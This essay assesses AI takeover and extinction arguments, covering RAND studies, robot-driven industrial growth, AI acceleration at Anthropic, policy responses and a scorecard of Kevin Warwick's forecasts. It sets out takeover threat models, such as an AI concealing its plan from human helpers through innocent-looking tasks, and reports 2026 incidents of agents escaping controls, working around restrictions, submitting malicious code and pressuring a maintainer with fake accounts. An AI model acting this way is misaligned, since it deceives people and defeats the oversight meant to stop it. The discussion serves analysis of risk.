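An AI could rely on hired help only to a limited extent, because people who helped it exterminate humanity would be killing themselves, whereas a crime boss's men expect to share in the profits. The AI would have to keep nearly all of its helpers from finding out. If each helper had a 1 per cent chance of working out the plan and warning somebody, the chance that nobody gave a warning would be about 90 per cent with 10 helpers, 37 per cent with 100 and practically nil with 1,000. An AI could improve these odds by giving each person a small, innocent-looking job, as spies do. Even so, a plan is easier to keep secret if it needs few people, and running an industrial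 economy takes a great many.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone, because they only need to make resistance look pointless. In May 1940 German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and a country of nine million surrendered. That is one death for about every 8,000 inhabitants, and at the same rate subduing the world would take roughly a million deaths. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to decide what to do with the survivors.

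The RAND study largely leaves out the important distinction between killing people and controlling them. Rotterdam is a poor illustration of this distinction, because Germany had invaded four days earlier and the Dutch were surrendering to an army already in their country. The figure of 1,150 also omits everyone who died in the fighting before the raid. The occupation that followed depended on soldiers and police. An AI would need an equivalent, either robots or people willing to enforce its orders. Plenty of people have enforced the orders of rulers they never met, so this requirement is easier to meet than RAND's requirement that a machine survive without any people.

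RAND has also studied an AI attack that does not require robots. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president. The scenario was called *Robot Insurgency*, but the attackers were rogue AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with software tools, and they launched a global cyberattack.

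Stopping such agents might be difficult. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) describes a RAND report on three last resorts: disabling electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, shutting down the whole Internet, and sending other AI programs to fight the rogue ones. None looked reliable. The explosion might provoke nuclear retaliation. The Internet has no central switch, and turning it off everywhere would ruin economies, much as Warwick had argued.

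### How fast robots could multiply

An AI that needed robots could wait for people to build them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, tries to estimate how long that might take. He assumes that AI can do any work a person can do at a computer, which he thinks present systems are far from achieving. He argues that such an AI could also operate machinery, because remote work already includes controlling things in real time and predicting how objects will move.

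He argues that robots can manage with crude hands if a good enough mind controls them. For generations, amputees have farmed and welded with a hook of two rigid fingers that feels nothing. Engineers can also redesign factories so that the work doesn't require fingers. This weakens Brooks's case about touch, although these amputees already understood the physical world very well.

Binder then asks how fast an economy could grow if it manufactured its own workers, using the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A simple invented example shows why the answer is so high. A country has equipment worth 100. Each year the equipment produces goods worth 120, and equipment worth 20 wears out. If people consume four-fifths of the output, 24 is left to reinvest. Replacing worn-out equipment takes 20 of that, so the stock grows by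 only 4 per cent. If the country reinvested all its output, it would have 100 left after replacements and would double its equipment in a year.

No country can do this now, because it would have no workers for the new factories. Robots would remove that limit. Binder calculates that output would then double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker on $30 an hour and never stopped would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, if electricity and repairs cost nothing.

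The early years would be different because there are so few robots now. If production only doubled each year from the 14,400 humanoids that Chinese firms shipped in 2025, it would take more than nine years to reach ten million a year. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years of human-level AI because investors would outbid other industries for machine tools, materials and workers. This is possible, since governments have quickly converted car factories to make weapons in wartime, but they had skilled workers and established designs.

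In reply to an objection, Binder says that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. The remaining tasks would hardly slow economic growth, but they matter more for human survival. As long as the machines could not keep running without people, people could still bargain or refuse to work.

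Binder worries about rulers as much as about machines. A government with automated factories and weapons would need neither taxpayers nor soldiers, and might ignore its citizens as some oil-rich governments do. People could lose control of their future this way even if every machine obeyed its orders.

### What AI agents did in 2026

All this concerns future machines, but in 2026 some existing AI agents did things on other people's computers that nobody had authorised. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Anthropic reported in October that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these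 cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the effects minimal.

The UK AI Security Institute described a test in July in which an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute said no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person outside the test, the model attacked just as often. But when researchers asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful, so its answers about right and wrong were a poor guide to its conduct. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the test does not show how often this would happen in normal use.

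These incidents are good evidence for a modest version of Wiener's warning. The agents acted quickly, did things their operators did not foresee, and needed no bodies. The fake accounts were also a small attempt to influence a person by deception, one of the abilities RAND said a machine would need. But nothing in the reports suggests that any agent aimed to kill people, controlled dangerous physical systems or could have survived without its company's computers, and even millions of successful break-ins would not supply what was missing.

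After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set out to build "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Advanced AI runs across many computers, so it has no single off switch like the "little gear" that President Trump predicted people would always have to stop a robot they disliked. Companies are adding layers of software that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and cut off the resources they use. Wiener had advised keeping a person in the loop, but OpenAI's plan removes the person because people may be too slow to shut an agent down, a concern Wiener would have recognised. The shutdown system then has to tell dangerous agents from useful ones by itself, and it may get this wrong.

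### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests AI systems, spent about eleven weeks studying confidential data at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of this increase in speed to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

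Anthropic's staff gave a far larger estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, those using the company's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR regarded this as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate is accurate, the company might be only twice as fast overall. If AI made half the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, a job that took 100 days would take 50 + 50/12, or about 54 days, which is less than a twofold speed-up.

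The finding bears on I. J. Good's argument that machines would design better machines. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (December 2025) dismissed Good's intelligence explosion as an idea with sixty years of history and no empirical support, and classed misaligned superintelligence as a speculative risk. That judgement now needs changing, because AI is measurably helping to build better AI. But an intelligence explosion also requires that the gains do not shrink from one generation to the next, and a single comparison of two periods cannot show that.

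The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz took a more alarming view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that if the trend simply continued, AI that fully automates its own improvement would be less than a year away. METR reported no sign of major obstacles to progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the study and was not confident. It also warned that its index uses tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this made the work harder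 to check, but said that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

None of this is a measurement of danger. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the organisation agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, though it thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a useful way of seeing what is missing. They define a gap:

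gap = what AI can do − what people can control.

If the first quantity grows faster than the second, the gap widens. METR estimated how fast the first quantity grew at one company but did not measure the second. Neither has an agreed unit, and the paper notes that safeguards may still have enough margin even if the gap widens.

### People and organisations as a brake

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think this transformation will be gradual, because people and organisations change slowly. AI may discover drugs much faster, for example, but the drugs must still go through clinical trials that take years.

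They also see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. When their team had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. METR's doubling concerns well-specified tasks, so the two findings are compatible, but they make it less likely that all research at Anthropic is twice as fast.

The slowness of organisations is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon gain the physical control that RAND says it would need. An AI cannot run power stations until electricity companies let it, and these companies are cautious, take years to adopt AI and may be stopped by regulators. The argument is weaker against hacking, because agents can break into a company that has not adopted them, as they did at Hugging Face. Slowness can even increase the danger, since a hospital takes months to replace old software that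 an agent may attack at once. Armies may also automate quickly if they believe that an enemy is about to do so, as Warwick feared.

*AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, from the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, rejects the claims that advanced AI will be slow to spread and that AI progress has strict speed limits. Neither side can prove its case from the history of electricity or the Internet, because neither technology could help install itself, as advanced AI might. Kapoor and his colleagues' practical advice holds whichever side is right. They call resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. Better disease surveillance and systems that work when the network fails would help whether the harm came from an AI, a criminal or an accident.

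### Who still laughs

Critics can no longer treat the fear of machines as a joke and expect most educated people to join in, as Warwick's critics could. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites an open letter from March 2023 that called for a pause in the largest AI experiments and questioned whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". In a YouGov poll the next month, 46 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, and 40 per cent were not. However, it is easy to express concern, and the pollsters did not ask how likely people thought this outcome was.

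Specialists still disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Grace and her colleagues' survey of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction or something as bad. Vermeer reports that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, and he doubts that such numbers are much use to governments. The lowest and highest of these figures call for completely different policies. Vermeer thinks extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but he writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it, and he favours more safety research.

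KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia did not. According to a newsletter by Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, 1,337 employees of the leading AI companies have asked the US government to help pace AI progress. Meanwhile, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before and preparing to sell shares to the public. One can call this hypocrisy, but a company would also act this way if it feared that its rivals would not stop.

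Some people still mock concerns about AI. In February 2026, Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quoted a popular left-wing podcaster who responded to a discussion of advanced AI by asking what would happen if China developed time travel or warp speed first. Winfield had made nearly the same comparison in 2014. The article's main exception on the left was Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already warning about AI.

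In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. By early December, according to a later Transformer article, *The strongest AI bills yet*, members of Congress had also proposed three major measures to regulate the most advanced systems. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of the four had become law. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and politicians had other reasons to act, including concerns about hacking and jobs. Still, a warning that once earned a professor the name Captain Cyborg now has sponsors in both chambers. Their support shows that the warning has become much more respectable, but it is not evidence that the warning is true.

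### Warwick's forecasts in December 2026

Anyone can make Warwick look like a prophet or a fool by choosing among his forecasts. The table takes the main ones in turn.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer matches some human thinking abilities | 2045 | AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics | Right, and early |
| Robots are as intelligent as humans | 2007 or 2010 | No robot can do the general work of a person | Wrong date; at least 16 years late |
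| Robots are more intelligent than humans | 2007 to 2047 | Not yet, but the range is still open | Untested |
| Computer brains have roughly human power | 2019 to 2029 | True of raw computing power on Moravec's estimate; disputed for intelligence | Partly right |
| Apocalyptic consequences are possible | From 2011 to 2016 | None occurred | No support by that date |
| Networks take over banking, share trading and commerce | No date | Programs do much of the trading, but people own the banks and can halt the exchanges | Partly right |
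| Nobody can switch off the Internet | Already true in 1997 | Governments can cut off a country, but hardly the whole world | Mostly right |
| An intelligent defence system fires first | No date | No publicly known case | Untested |
| Machines protect themselves and resist being stopped | No date | Agents have evaded restrictions, apparently to finish tasks | Open |
| Machines begin to take over | 2100 | People still decide | Untested |
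| Machines keep humans as labourers | 2050 | No sign of it | Untested |

The early dates for robots are the clearest failure. Warwick, or the people who summarised him, tied human-level intelligence to robots, but machthe reasoning of machines advanced well before their manual skill. Sceptics in 1997 were right to doubt that robots would be as intelligent as people by 2010, but they would have been wrong to doubt that any machine would match the best human mathematicians in Warwick's lifetime.

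The forecasts for the Internet and trading have held up better, although control of trading has not passed to the programs as Warwick expected. Exchanges automatically halt trading when prices fall too far, so machines check other machines using rules that people wrote.

The prediction of labour camps in 2050 can be tested in 2034. A labourer who started work at 12 and was worn out at 28 in 2050 would have started in 2034, so machines would have to be running the camps by then.
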